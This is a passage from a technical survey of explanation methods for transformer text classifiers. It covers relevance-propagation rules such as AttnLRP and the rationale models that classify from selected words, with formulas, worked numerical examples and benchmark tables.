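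Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much relevance survives. Write $\tilde{x}$ for the $N$ inputs after the subtraction of the mean, a linear step that loses nothing, and $\sigma$ for the whole denominator. The slope of output $j$ with respect to input $i$ has two parts, one for the numerator and one for the denominator:

$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde{x}_i} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{\sigma} - \frac{\tilde{x}_i \tilde{x}_j}{N\sigma^3}$$

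Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are equal and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $\tilde{x}_i$ and adding up over $i$ gives $y_j(1 - \text{Var}(x)/\sigma^2)$. Every output's relevance therefore shrinks by the same factor on its way down:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\epsilon + \text{Var}(x)}\right) \sum_j R(y_j)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon$ at one millionth, only about a millionth of the total gets through.

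The individual shares need not be small, but they cancel, and they can mislead. For example, with inputs of 1 and 7 and no subtraction of the mean, the root mean square is 5 and the outputs are 0.2 and 1.4. If the score is the sum of the outputs, 1.6, gradient times input assigns the inputs relevances of 0.168 and −0.168. The 7 supplied most of the score but receives negative relevance, because raising it further would increase the divisor by a larger proportion than the sum.

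Attention breaks conservation less drastically. Gradient times input follows each token through its value and also through the matches, and so counts some of its influence more than once. Under the simplifying assumption that the matches and the token vectors average zero, Ali and colleagues obtain

$$\text{relevance in} = \text{relevance out} + 2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

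where $f$ is the score and $\text{Cov}_j$ is the covariance under the attention weights of token $j$. If the tokens with the strongest matches also push the score upwards, the head receives too much relevance, and in the opposite case it receives too little. The covariance will rarely be zero, since the matches are computed from the same vectors.

The remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants while computing the explanation. Attention then becomes a linear layer with weights $p_{ij}$, normalisation becomes a linear layer too, and the basic rule applies to both. For attention it reads

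$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} p_{i'j}} R(y_j)$$

This is the all-to-signal rule with the attention weight as the gate. In the example with 1 and 7, a constant divisor of 5 yields relevances of 0.2 and 1.4, which add up to the score. A programmer only has to mark these factors as constants and run ordinary gradient times input. On short film-review sentences, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per text with this change and 0.017 without it. The change saves time because the program computes fewer gradients.

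They tested the rules on SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled positive or negative. In one test they replaced every token with an unknown-word marker, restored the tokens in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. In another they removed tokens, starting with the least relevant, and measured the squared change in the scores, which should stay small.

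| Method | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 0.908 | 1.56 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.907 | 1.78 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 2.02 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 |
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the values, and on the first test it is not much better than chance. Nearly all of the improvement over gradient times input comes from the normalisation rule. Adding the attention rule to the normalisation rule gains only 0.001 when tokens are restored, though it helps more when they are removed. On the longer IMDB reviews, the attention rule by itself lowered the first measure from 0.920 to 0.911. These experiments therefore strongly support treating the normalising factor as constant, but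 give weaker support for treating the attention weights as constant.

They also compared the sum of the relevances with the score it should equal. With both rules the sum was close to the score, and the small gaps probably come from biases. With gradient times input the sum did not match the score, and for a network that classified handwritten digits it tended to fall as the score rose.

### Sending relevance through the attention weights

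If attention weights are treated as constants, the explanation shows which values the model combined but gives no relevance to the queries and keys that determined the weights. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides relevance between the weights and the values, and passes the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

For the products they use the half rule. They justify it with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be switched on from zero. In a product of two, whichever factor comes last brings the whole output with it, so on average each deserves half. Applied to all the products in an attention head, and leaving out the stabiliser, the rule is

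$$R(p_{ij}) = \sum_d \frac{p_{ij} v_{id}}{2\, y_{jd}} R(y_{jd}), \qquad R(v_{id}) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij} v_{id}}{2\, y_{jd}} R(y_{jd})$$

where $d$ runs over the components of the vectors. The softmax has a rule of its own. For the matches $q_i$ of one token and their weights $p_i$,

$$R(q_i) = q_i \Big( R(p_i) - p_i \sum_k R(p_k) \Big)$$

A further application of the half rule then splits each match's relevance between query and key.

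The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. For example, if two tokens have matches of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight carries a relevance of 1 and the second carries none, the rule passes 0.27 to the first match and nothing to the second, so the remaining 0.73 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by comparing it to a bias. When all $N$ matches are zero, softmax still outputs weights of $1/N$, so part of its output does not come from its inputs.

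AttnLRP keeps the constant factor for layer normalisation and derives it from a Taylor expansion around zero. For the softmax, it expands around the actual input. The paper points out that doing the same for normalisation would have lost almost all the relevance to the bias term. Sixt and Landgraf's objection to deep Taylor decomposition applies here. A derivation that allows a different reference point for each layer can justify quite different rules, so the case for AttnLRP has to rest on experiments.

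Experiments by Achtibat and colleagues favoured AttnLRP. The researchers deleted the most relevant tokens first, then the least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves, where larger is better. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 classifying IMDB reviews, the area was 2.50 for AttnLRP, 1.72 with constant attention weights and 0.12 for gradient times input. For predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and constant attention 7.85. A version of attention rollout weighted by gradients came fairly close to AttnLRP, with 9.79.

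Achtibat and colleagues also used a question-answering dataset in which the passage containing the answer is marked. With Flan-T5, the most relevant token lay inside the marked answer in 94% of cases under AttnLRP and 91% with constant attention. With Mixtral, the figures were 96% and 50%. Mixtral sends each token through a few of several expert subnetworks and multiplies their outputs by weights from another softmax, so a rule for products applies to much more of its computation. They acknowledge that the test assumes the model relied only on the marked answer, and they treat it as a measure of plausibility.

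The half rule also has a simple implementation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* replaces each product $ab$ with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}ab + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\right]_{\text{constant}}$$

The output is unchanged, but the slope for $a$ is now $b/2$, so gradient times input gives $a$ half of the product's relevance. The softmax needs no change, because its rule is already gradient times input for that layer. This method ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

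### One function, two explanations

Under the half rule, a factor's relevance awkwardly depends on how the program groups the multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A program that computes (2 × 3) × 4 first gives 12 to the bracket and 12 to the 4, then splits the bracket's 12 equally between the 2 and the 3, so the factors receive 6, 6 and 12. A program that computes 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Both programs compute the same function, and occlusion gives every factor 24 in both.

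The half rule therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with the same outputs for all inputs receive the same explanations. Treating the three factors as a single operation gives a third answer, because the Shapley argument then assigns 8 to each. Giving all the relevance to one factor, the signal, avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the signal. If the 4 is chosen, it receives 24 under both bracketings.

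To test whether the effect matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small attention networks without softmax to recognise handwritten digits. The networks shared all their weights, but one multiplied queries by keys first and the other multiplied keys by values first. Their outputs were identical, but the pixel relevances from AttnLRP had a correlation of only 0.79 between the two. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the actual one, gave the same explanation for both networks. It does so by design, because it uses only the function's slopes. Even so, its correlation with occlusion was −0.37.

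An ordinary transformer applies a softmax between the two multiplications, so they cannot be rearranged in this way. The example is therefore better evidence that the half rule's shares are arbitrary than that two copies of BERT will receive conflicting explanations. The softmax rule has a similar weakness. Raising the matches in the earlier example from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1 leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevances from 0.27 and 0 to 0.54 and −0.27. Adding a constant to every match does not change the model's output, but it can reverse the order or sign of the matches' relevances.

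You and colleagues then studied BERT classifiers for SST and IMDB. They calculated the correlation between the tokens' relevances and their occlusion values for each text, then averaged it over all texts. They also measured the area between deletion curves.

| Method | SST: correlation with occlusion | SST: deletion measure | IMDB: correlation with occlusion | IMDB: deletion measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
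| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, holding attention constant more than doubles the agreement with occlusion. This is surprising, because masking a token also changes the attention every other token receives, which the constant rule does not account for. You and colleagues attribute the difference to the softmax rule's reliance on slopes at the actual input. When the matches are large but nearly equal, the attention weights are almost even and their slopes barely differ between tokens, although removing a token could change the output considerably.

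They tested this by bypassing the softmax in only some of BERT's twelve layers. On SST, bypassing it in the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than bypassing it in all twelve, and bypassing it in layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32. They conclude that the rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well, because bypassing the softmax in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while bypassing it in the first eight raised it to 0.30.

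### Is occlusion a fair reference?

The deletion measure does not support the ranking by correlation. On this measure, AttnLRP does better on SST (0.83 to 0.79) and constant attention does better on IMDB (6.75 to 6.36). Occlusion does slightly worse than both on SST and much worse on IMDB. If the deletion measure reflects the quality of an explanation, a method that matched occlusion perfectly would explain the classifier worse than either propagation rule.

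Occlusion may do badly on long reviews because they usually contain several reasons for the same verdict, which makes most occlusion values small and uninformative. The deletion test on IMDB also removed tokens in blocks of sixteen, while occlusion removed them one at a time. The effect of removing sixteen tokens together can be very different from the sum of their separate effects. You and colleagues also acknowledge that masking produces inputs unlike those the model saw in training.

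Occlusion is a fair reference for someone who wants occlusion values but lacks the compute for them. It requires one run of the model per token, while relevance propagation needs only one forward and one backward run. You and your colleagues mostly present propagation this way, as an approximation that takes less compute. For a reader who wants to know which words the model used, a low correlation may only mean that using a word is different from being affected by its removal, as it was in a network with two hidden units. The highest correlation in the table, 0.52, is too low to be reassuring for either purpose.

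### No rule wins on every model

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tests explanations on subject-verb agreement instead of using deletion. It uses about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between it and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". A model that prefers "are" to "is" should do so because of "keys", so a good explanation should rank the subject near the top. The results include another method, ALTI-Logit, which adds up each layer's direct contribution to the final score. It also holds attention weights constant, but it doesn't trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers that transform each token separately. The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

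| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not applicable | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random relevances | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama but does worse than both constant-attention methods on GPT-2. On BERT, the plain gradient does as well as AttnLRP. Results are similar for the larger models in each family. The paper does not explain why the results differ between architectures that share most of their components. Gradient times input without the special rules is below chance on GPT-2 small, as expected from the derivation for layer normalisation.

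These figures also conflict with the correlations on SST, where constant attention did better on BERT. One BERT model filled in a missing verb while the other judged a sentence's sentiment, and the two evaluations measured success differently. For now, there is little basis for choosing a rule to explain a transformer other than testing the rules on the same model and task.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks the internal components of language models, such as attention heads, by training a mask that keeps some of them and replaces the others with their values for a different input. The method beat every baseline tested, including AttnLRP, by a statistically significant margin. But the benchmark tested how well each method locates the parts of a model that carry out a task. A rule could do badly at that and still be useful for finding the words behind a single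 decision.

### Position and other overlooked operations

A transformer has to know the order of the words, since attention by itself treats a sentence as an unordered set. Some models, BERT among them, add a learned position vector $P_i$ to the word vector $E_i$. Others, including LLaMA, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, observe that earlier propagation methods assign no relevance to position. For added vectors, they divide the relevance of the sum $z_i$ by the epsilon rule, component by component:

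$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon} R(z_i)$$

For rotations, they treat the rotation at each layer as an extra input and give it relevance from the rotated queries and keys.

They describe the earlier methods as violating conservation, but when vectors are added together, whether conservation holds depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues took the sum of the word and position vectors as the input when they checked their totals, so no relevance was missing. A highlighted word's score then reflects both the word and its position, which may be all a reader needs.

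On IMDB reviews classified by LLaMA 2, including position raised the area under the restoring curve from 0.779 for AttnLRP to 0.796. The relevance of position alone scored 0.771, almost as much as the relevance of the words. Bakish and colleagues see this as proof that position carries an important part of the signal. It could also mean that a token's positional relevance mostly reflects how much attention the token received, whatever its place in the text. Their final step also complicates the comparison, because it adds up only the positive relevances from each layer. Without this step, the score fell to 0.759, below that of AttnLRP. Leaving out negative relevances also hides which words counted against the class.

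Each new architecture has so far required new rules and new software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which is meant to remove this need by attaching a rule to each elementary operation, such as an addition or a matrix product, rather than to each type of layer. Deep learning software already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients, but the graph lacks some values that relevance rules need. For example, the derivative of $a + b$ is 1 with respect to each term, so the software doesn't store $a$ and $b$, but a relevance rule needs their values to divide relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division at such a point, continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$, and then completes the postponed steps.

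Its rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and sound. On the question-answering dataset that Achtibat and colleagues used, the most relevant token was in the marked answer for 93.7% of the questions with RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, and for 95.1% with Flan-T5-large.

Coverage is useful in practice, but it doesn't establish which rule is right. Lee and Millan Arias's example rule for addition divides relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. If the terms are 3 and −1, the basic rule gives them 3/2 and −1/2 of the relevance, while the absolute rule gives them 3/4 and 1/4, so the term that lowered the sum gets a positive share. Working operation by operation also makes explanations more sensitive to how the program was written, because a product of three factors can appear in the graph as (ab)c or a(bc).

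### One class score or a difference of two

All these rules start from a value at the top of the network. So far that value has been the score of one class, but a classifier's decision depends on how that score compares with the others. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between their scores.

Take the film review that scores 1.8 for positive and 0.6 for negative, and suppose that propagation divides the two scores like this:

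| Target | superb | slow | but | other tokens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive score | 2.4 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Negative score | −1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Positive minus negative | 3.4 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

A token's relevance for the difference between the two class scores is the difference between its relevances for each class, because each rule multiplies the incoming relevance by factors that do not depend on the target. The other tokens had almost no influence on the decision, because they supported the negative class almost as much as the positive class, for which their relevance was 0.5. "Slow" matters more to the decision than its relevance of −0.8 suggests.

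Ali and colleagues explained such a difference in scores to look for bias in a publicly available sentiment classifier. They found no consistent contrast between men's and women's names, but names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the decision towards positive, and "castro" and "saddam hussein" towards negative. The verb experiment likewise explains the score of one verb form minus that of the other, which removes the relevance of words that raise both scores equally.

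When a language model writes freely, it is difficult to find the right alternative to compare with its output. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures of small language models on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. They used AttnLRP to explain why a model preferred a wrong token to a better one. Four language models proposed the token at which each answer first went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. Substituting the alternative token had to correct the rest of the answer, and its score had to be at least 1 lower than the wrong token's.

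Only 17.0% to 40.7% of the failures met these conditions, depending on the test, about 196 cases in all. Even among these, Tan and colleagues found the explanations informative for some failures and not for others. The strict selection makes their result more favourable than it would be for failures in general, because many wrong answers have no single token at which a different choice would have led to the right answer.

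A text classifier has a fixed list of classes, so the alternatives to its prediction are known in advance. With more than two classes, someone still has to choose which alternative to compare the prediction with. If a model assigns a newsgroup post to the space topic, there may be nineteen alternatives, and a word like "circuit" might be evidence for space when compared with religion but against it when compared with electronics.

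## Rationales: classifiers that see only the words they select

A rationale model limits the classifier's input to selected tokens, whereas relevance propagation divides a score after the classifier processes the whole text. The model's selector outputs a mask $h = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$ of ones and zeros over the $n$ tokens, and its predictor receives only $h \odot x$, in which zeros replace the vector of every dropped token.

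A mask contains less information than a list of relevances. If "superb" has a relevance of +2.4 and "slow" has −0.8, a mask that keeps both words gives each a 1, so it doesn't show that they affect the score in opposite directions or that "superb" counts three times as much. But the predictor cannot have used the content of a word the mask drops, whereas a word with a relevance of zero may have affected the score in ways that cancelled out.

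This guarantee holds only if the mask acts on the predictor's input. Attention mixes the tokens' vectors, so masking after the first layer would leave some information about dropped words in the vectors of the kept words. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) uses BERT for both parts of the model and multiplies the predictor's word vectors by the mask before BERT adds the position vectors. The predictor therefore also receives the positions of the kept words. The choice of words can also carry a signal about the class, a problem known as label encoding.

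### The selector, the predictor and the loss

Lei and colleagues trained both parts together on beer reviews whose writers had also given star ratings for appearance, smell, palate and taste. The task was to predict a rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Their selector is a recurrent network that reads the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of being kept. In the simpler version the choices are independent, so the probability of a whole mask is a product:

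$$p(h \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(h_t \mid x)$$

In the other version, each choice also depends on the choices for earlier words, which makes it easier to select a phrase or to avoid selecting the same word twice. During training, the program draws a mask from these probabilities, the predictor computes a rating from the kept words, and the pair incurs a cost:

$$\text{cost}(h) = \big(m_p(h \odot x) - y\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t h_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |h_t - h_{t-1}|$$

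The first term is the squared prediction error. The second adds $\lambda_1$ for each kept word, and the third adds $\lambda_2$ each time the mask switches between keeping and dropping words.

Here $y$ is the reviewer's own rating. Lei and colleagues' definition requires a rationale to yield nearly the same prediction as the full text, but this objective rewards words that predict the label, without comparing the two predictions. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes such models as explaining the connection between a text and its label, rather than the output of a particular classifier.

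The penalties are easy to compute for a ten-word version of the film review: "The acting is superb, but the plot is very slow." Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and made $\lambda_2$ twice as large. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0006$, four possible masks cost the following:

| Kept words | Mask | Words | Breaks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting is superb | 0111000000 | 3 | 2 | 0.0021 |
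| acting, superb, slow | 0101000001 | 3 | 5 | 0.0039 |
| the whole sentence | 1111111111 | 10 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| nothing | 0000000000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scattered mask covers both sides of the review, but the training objective favours it over the contiguous mask only if it lowers the squared error by more than 0.0018. That is a large reduction, given that a network reading full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087. The scattered mask also incurs a larger penalty than keeping the entire sentence. Penalising breaks favours phrases, but it favours the full and empty masks even more, because neither has any breaks.

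Liu and colleagues use a now common variant that replaces the charge per word with a charge for missing a target share $s$:

$$\lambda_1 \left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t - s \right| + \lambda_2 \sum_{t=2}^{n} |h_t - h_{t-1}|$$

With $s = 0.3$, the length penalty is zero for the two three-word masks, $0.3\lambda_1$ for the empty mask and $0.7\lambda_1$ for the full mask. Dai and Goebel square the difference between the number of kept tokens and the target number, so the penalty for being ten tokens over is a hundred times the penalty for being one over.

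### Why sampled masks make training noisy

Training should minimise the average cost over all masks, weighted by their probabilities. A ten-word sentence has 1,024 masks, but a beer review of average length, about 145 words, has more than $10^{43}$. Lei and colleagues therefore sample a few masks per review. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through the sampling step, because a sampled mask does not change smoothly with the probabilities. They use an identity that needs only the cost of each sampled mask and the slope of its log-probability with respect to the selector's parameters $\theta$:

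$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(h)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(h)\, \frac{\partial \log p(h \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

The estimate is right on average, but single samples can be far off. Suppose the selector keeps a word with probability 0.5, and the loss is 1.0 if the word is kept and 1.2 if it is dropped. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the word's score is 0.5 for keeping and −0.5 for dropping. A single sample gives an estimate of 0.5 or −0.6, while the true gradient is −0.05. Both estimates are at least ten times as large as the true gradient in magnitude. The positive one, which occurs half the time, also has the wrong sign and makes the selector more likely to drop a useful word. In a real review, the loss also depends on more than a hundred other choices made at the same time, which adds noise to the estimate for every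 word.

Subtracting a baseline, meaning a typical cost, from each sampled cost reduces the noise. With a baseline of 1.1, both samples in the example give exactly −0.05. In practice the program has to estimate the baseline, for example from a running average, and the right value differs from text to text.

Dai and Goebel also describe a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector learns which words are useful from the predictor's errors, but the predictor learns only from the words the selector picks, and both perform poorly at the start. Dai and Goebel train a small rationale model to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger one, and report that this improves the small model's accuracy on film reviews and images.

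### The beer review experiment

People who like a beer tend to rate everything about it highly. In the full collection of about 1.5 million reviews, the average correlation between the ratings for any two aspects was 63.5%, so a model could predict the appearance rating from praise for the taste. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues picked reviews whose rating for the target aspect was hard to predict from the other ratings, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They tested the model's word selections on 994 reviews in which annotators had marked which aspects each sentence was about. Precision is the percentage of selected words that are in a sentence about the target aspect.

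| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale model, dependent choices | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Rationale model, independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Attention baseline | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Bigram linear model | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |

For appearance, the model with dependent choices kept 14% of the words and the other methods 13%. For smell and palate, all methods kept 7%. The attention baseline selects the words with the largest attention weights, and the linear model selects the words and word pairs with the largest learned weights.

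The rationale model's precision is impressive given that it never saw a marked sentence in training, but precision is a lenient measure here. Any word in the right sentence counts as correct, whether it is "ruby" or "the", and omitting most of what the reviewer wrote about the aspect does not lower the score. The result also depends on the choice of reviews. If the aspect ratings had kept their original correlations, words about taste would have helped to predict the appearance rating, and the training objective does not distinguish such a shortcut from a description of the beer's colour.

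Selection can also improve performance. Lei and colleagues also applied the method to finding similar questions on a technical forum, where posts contain much irrelevant detail. Rationales with 11.6% of the words scored 54.6 in mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, compared with 53.0 for the full question bodies. The questions' titles scored higher than both, at 60.0.

### Masks that gradients can pass through

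Later models change the sampling step so that ordinary gradients work. One popular technique, Gumbel-Softmax, draws random noise $g_t$ first and then computes a soft mask value from it:

$$\tilde{h}_t = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{l_t + g_t}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $l_t$ is the selector's score for keeping the token minus its score for dropping it, and $\tau$ is a temperature. If $l_t + g_t$ is 1, a temperature of 5 gives 0.55 and a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.99995. Dai and Goebel lower the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training. The predictor receives the value rounded to 0 or 1, while the gradient comes from the unrounded value. This gradient is less noisy than the sampled one, but it is approximate because the prediction uses the rounded value.

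Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoid the rounding with a random variable that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers $a$ and $b$. The program draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$k = \left(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r - l)k, \qquad h = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

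The first step yields a variable with a Kumaraswamy distribution, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. The second stretches it to a wider range, for example from $l = -0.1$ to $r = 1.1$, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With $a = b = 0.5$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $t = -0.057$, which drops the word. A draw of 0.5 gives $h = 0.575$, and a draw of 0.9 gives $t = 1.076$, which keeps the word in full. For a fixed $u$, the result changes smoothly with $a$ and $b$, except for kinks where $t$ equals 0 or 1.

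The probability of dropping a word also has an exact formula:

$$P(h_t = 0) = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{-l}{r-l}\right)^{a}\right)^{b}$$

It comes to 0.157 in this example. Adding up $1 - P(h_t = 0)$ over the text gives the expected number of kept words, and a similar sum gives the expected number of breaks, so training can penalise both without sampling noise. Bastings and colleagues also let training adjust the weight of the penalty:

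$$\max_{\lambda} \min_{\theta}\; \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\,(R - r^*)$$

where $R$ is the expected share of kept words and $r^*$ is the target. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the model keeps too much and falls when it keeps too little. Nobody has to find by trial and error the fixed weight that happens to produce, say, 13%.

On the beer reviews, the stretched variable reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance with 13% of the words, compared with 94.8% for a reimplementation of the sampled binary mask. For palate, the figures were 89.8% and 80.5%, with 7% of the words. On SST, here with five classes from very negative to very positive, a classifier that used the full text scored 47.4. With about 40% of the text, the stretched variable scored 45.84 and the sampled binary mask 42.22.

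For each word, these masks can be 0, 1 or an intermediate value, and at test time the model uses whichever is most likely. With an intermediate value, the word's vector reaches the predictor at reduced strength. A highlight that marks all nonzero words the same way doesn't show this.

### Choosing the best mask within a budget

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, remove the randomness altogether. Their selector gives each token a score $s_t$, and the score of a mask is

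$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_t s_t h_t + \sum_t r_{t,t+1}\, h_t h_{t+1}, \qquad \sum_t h_t \le B$$

The bonus $r_{t,t+1} \geq 0$ rewards keeping two neighbouring tokens, and the budget $B$ is a hard limit on length. In the ten-word sentence, "acting is superb" earns two bonuses and the scattered mask none. Picking the best binary mask would again block the gradient, since a small change in the scores usually leaves the best mask as it was. The model therefore allows values between 0 and 1 and subtracts a quadratic term:

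$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in [0,1]^n} \Big(\text{score}(h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t h_t^2\Big)$$

Suppose three tokens score 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the budget is one token and there are no bonuses. The solution subtracts 0.55 from each score and replaces negative results with zero, which gives a mask of 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The entries sum to exactly the budget, and each nonzero entry changes smoothly with the scores. At test time Guerreiro and Martins divide the scores by a temperature of 0.001, which changes this mask to 1, 0 and 0.

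Guerreiro and Martins trained each method with five random seeds, and the older methods' results varied widely. On hotel reviews, F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) ranged from 0.90 to 0.92 for SPECTRA, from 0.62 to 0.69 for sampled binary masks, and from 0.34 to 0.64 for sampled masks with a running-average baseline. Models with sampled masks tended to keep the whole text or none of it, as one might expect from a penalty on breaks, and the researchers had to impose a fixed rationale length at test time. The stretched Kumaraswamy variable did almost as well as SPECTRA on the hotel reviews, but on some datasets a few seeds produced empty rationales.

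They also trained SPECTRA with different budgets. The table gives F1 from one run per budget and from five runs for the full text. AgNews contains news items in four classes, and SST here has two.

| Share of words allowed | SST | AgNews | IMDB | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.578 | 0.870 | 0.891 | 0.875 |
| 5% | 0.726 | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| 10% | 0.799 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.890 |
| 20% | 0.803 | 0.918 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
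| Full text | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

On the longer IMDB and hotel reviews, the model performed almost as well with only 2% of the words as with the full text. On SST, whose texts are single sentences, keeping 2% left it not far above chance. Two percent of a twenty-word sentence is less than half a word, so percentages are a poor way to compare sparsity across datasets.

The IMDB column also shows why rationales are often incomplete. If a few words are nearly enough for the prediction, adding more hardly improves it, so training does little to make the model select them. Liu and colleagues give the example of the review "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", where either half is enough to identify the label. Suppose that each half adds 3 to the difference between the positive and the negative score. The first half lowers the prediction loss (the negative logarithm of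 the correct label's probability) from 0.693 to 0.049. Adding the second lowers it only to 0.002, a gain that a small length penalty can outweigh. The rationale then contains only one of two equally good reasons, and a reader cannot tell from it that the other exists.

Liu and colleagues therefore train the selector to choose the words that produce the longest vector in the predictor's final encoding layer, instead of training it to minimize the prediction loss. Their theory is that a network responds strongly to input it has learned to use and weakly to everything else. The new goal produced better rationales than the standard objective and several of its variants on four text datasets. However, the theory would apply equally to a shortcut the network has learned.

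### A prior on length, and help from annotators

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020), select whole sentences. They start from the information bottleneck, the principle that a compressed version of an input should retain as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about everything else. From this they derive the loss

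$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid h \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \left( p_j \log \frac{p_j}{\pi} + (1 - p_j) \log \frac{1 - p_j}{1 - \pi} \right)$$

Here $q(y \mid h \odot x)$ is the probability that the predictor gives the correct label, $p_j$ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence $j$, and $\pi$ is a prior, the share of sentences that a rationale should contain. The bracket measures how far $p_j$ departs from the prior. With $\pi = 0.1$, it is 0 for $p_j = 0.1$, 1.76 for $p_j = 0.9$ and 0.07 for $p_j = 0.01$. A penalty on the number of sentences always pushes probabilities down, whereas this one pushes them up when they fall below $\pi$. A selector that gave every sentence a probability of 0.1 would incur no penalty, but it would choose at random. Departing from 0.1 therefore helps only when it reduces the prediction loss enough to offset the penalty.

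This control is weaker than it looks. Once the selector is certain about every sentence, each kept sentence adds 2.30 to the bottleneck term and each dropped one adds 0.11, so the term grows by 2.20 with each additional sentence kept. The bottleneck then works just like a penalty on the number of sentences kept. In practice, the average share of selected sentences was close to the prior on four of five datasets, but on FEVER it was 0.21 for a prior of 0.10. With a count penalty that switched off below the target, the share was further from the target on most datasets. On BoolQ, for example, it was 0.04 for a target of 0.20. Paranjape and colleagues, who made these measurements, avoid the issue at test time by keeping the top-ranked share $\pi$ of the sentences.

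Their experiments also show how much human annotation helps. For a quarter of the training examples, they used rationales marked by people and added a term that penalises low probabilities for the marked sentences:

$$-\gamma \sum_j \hat{h}_j \log p_j$$

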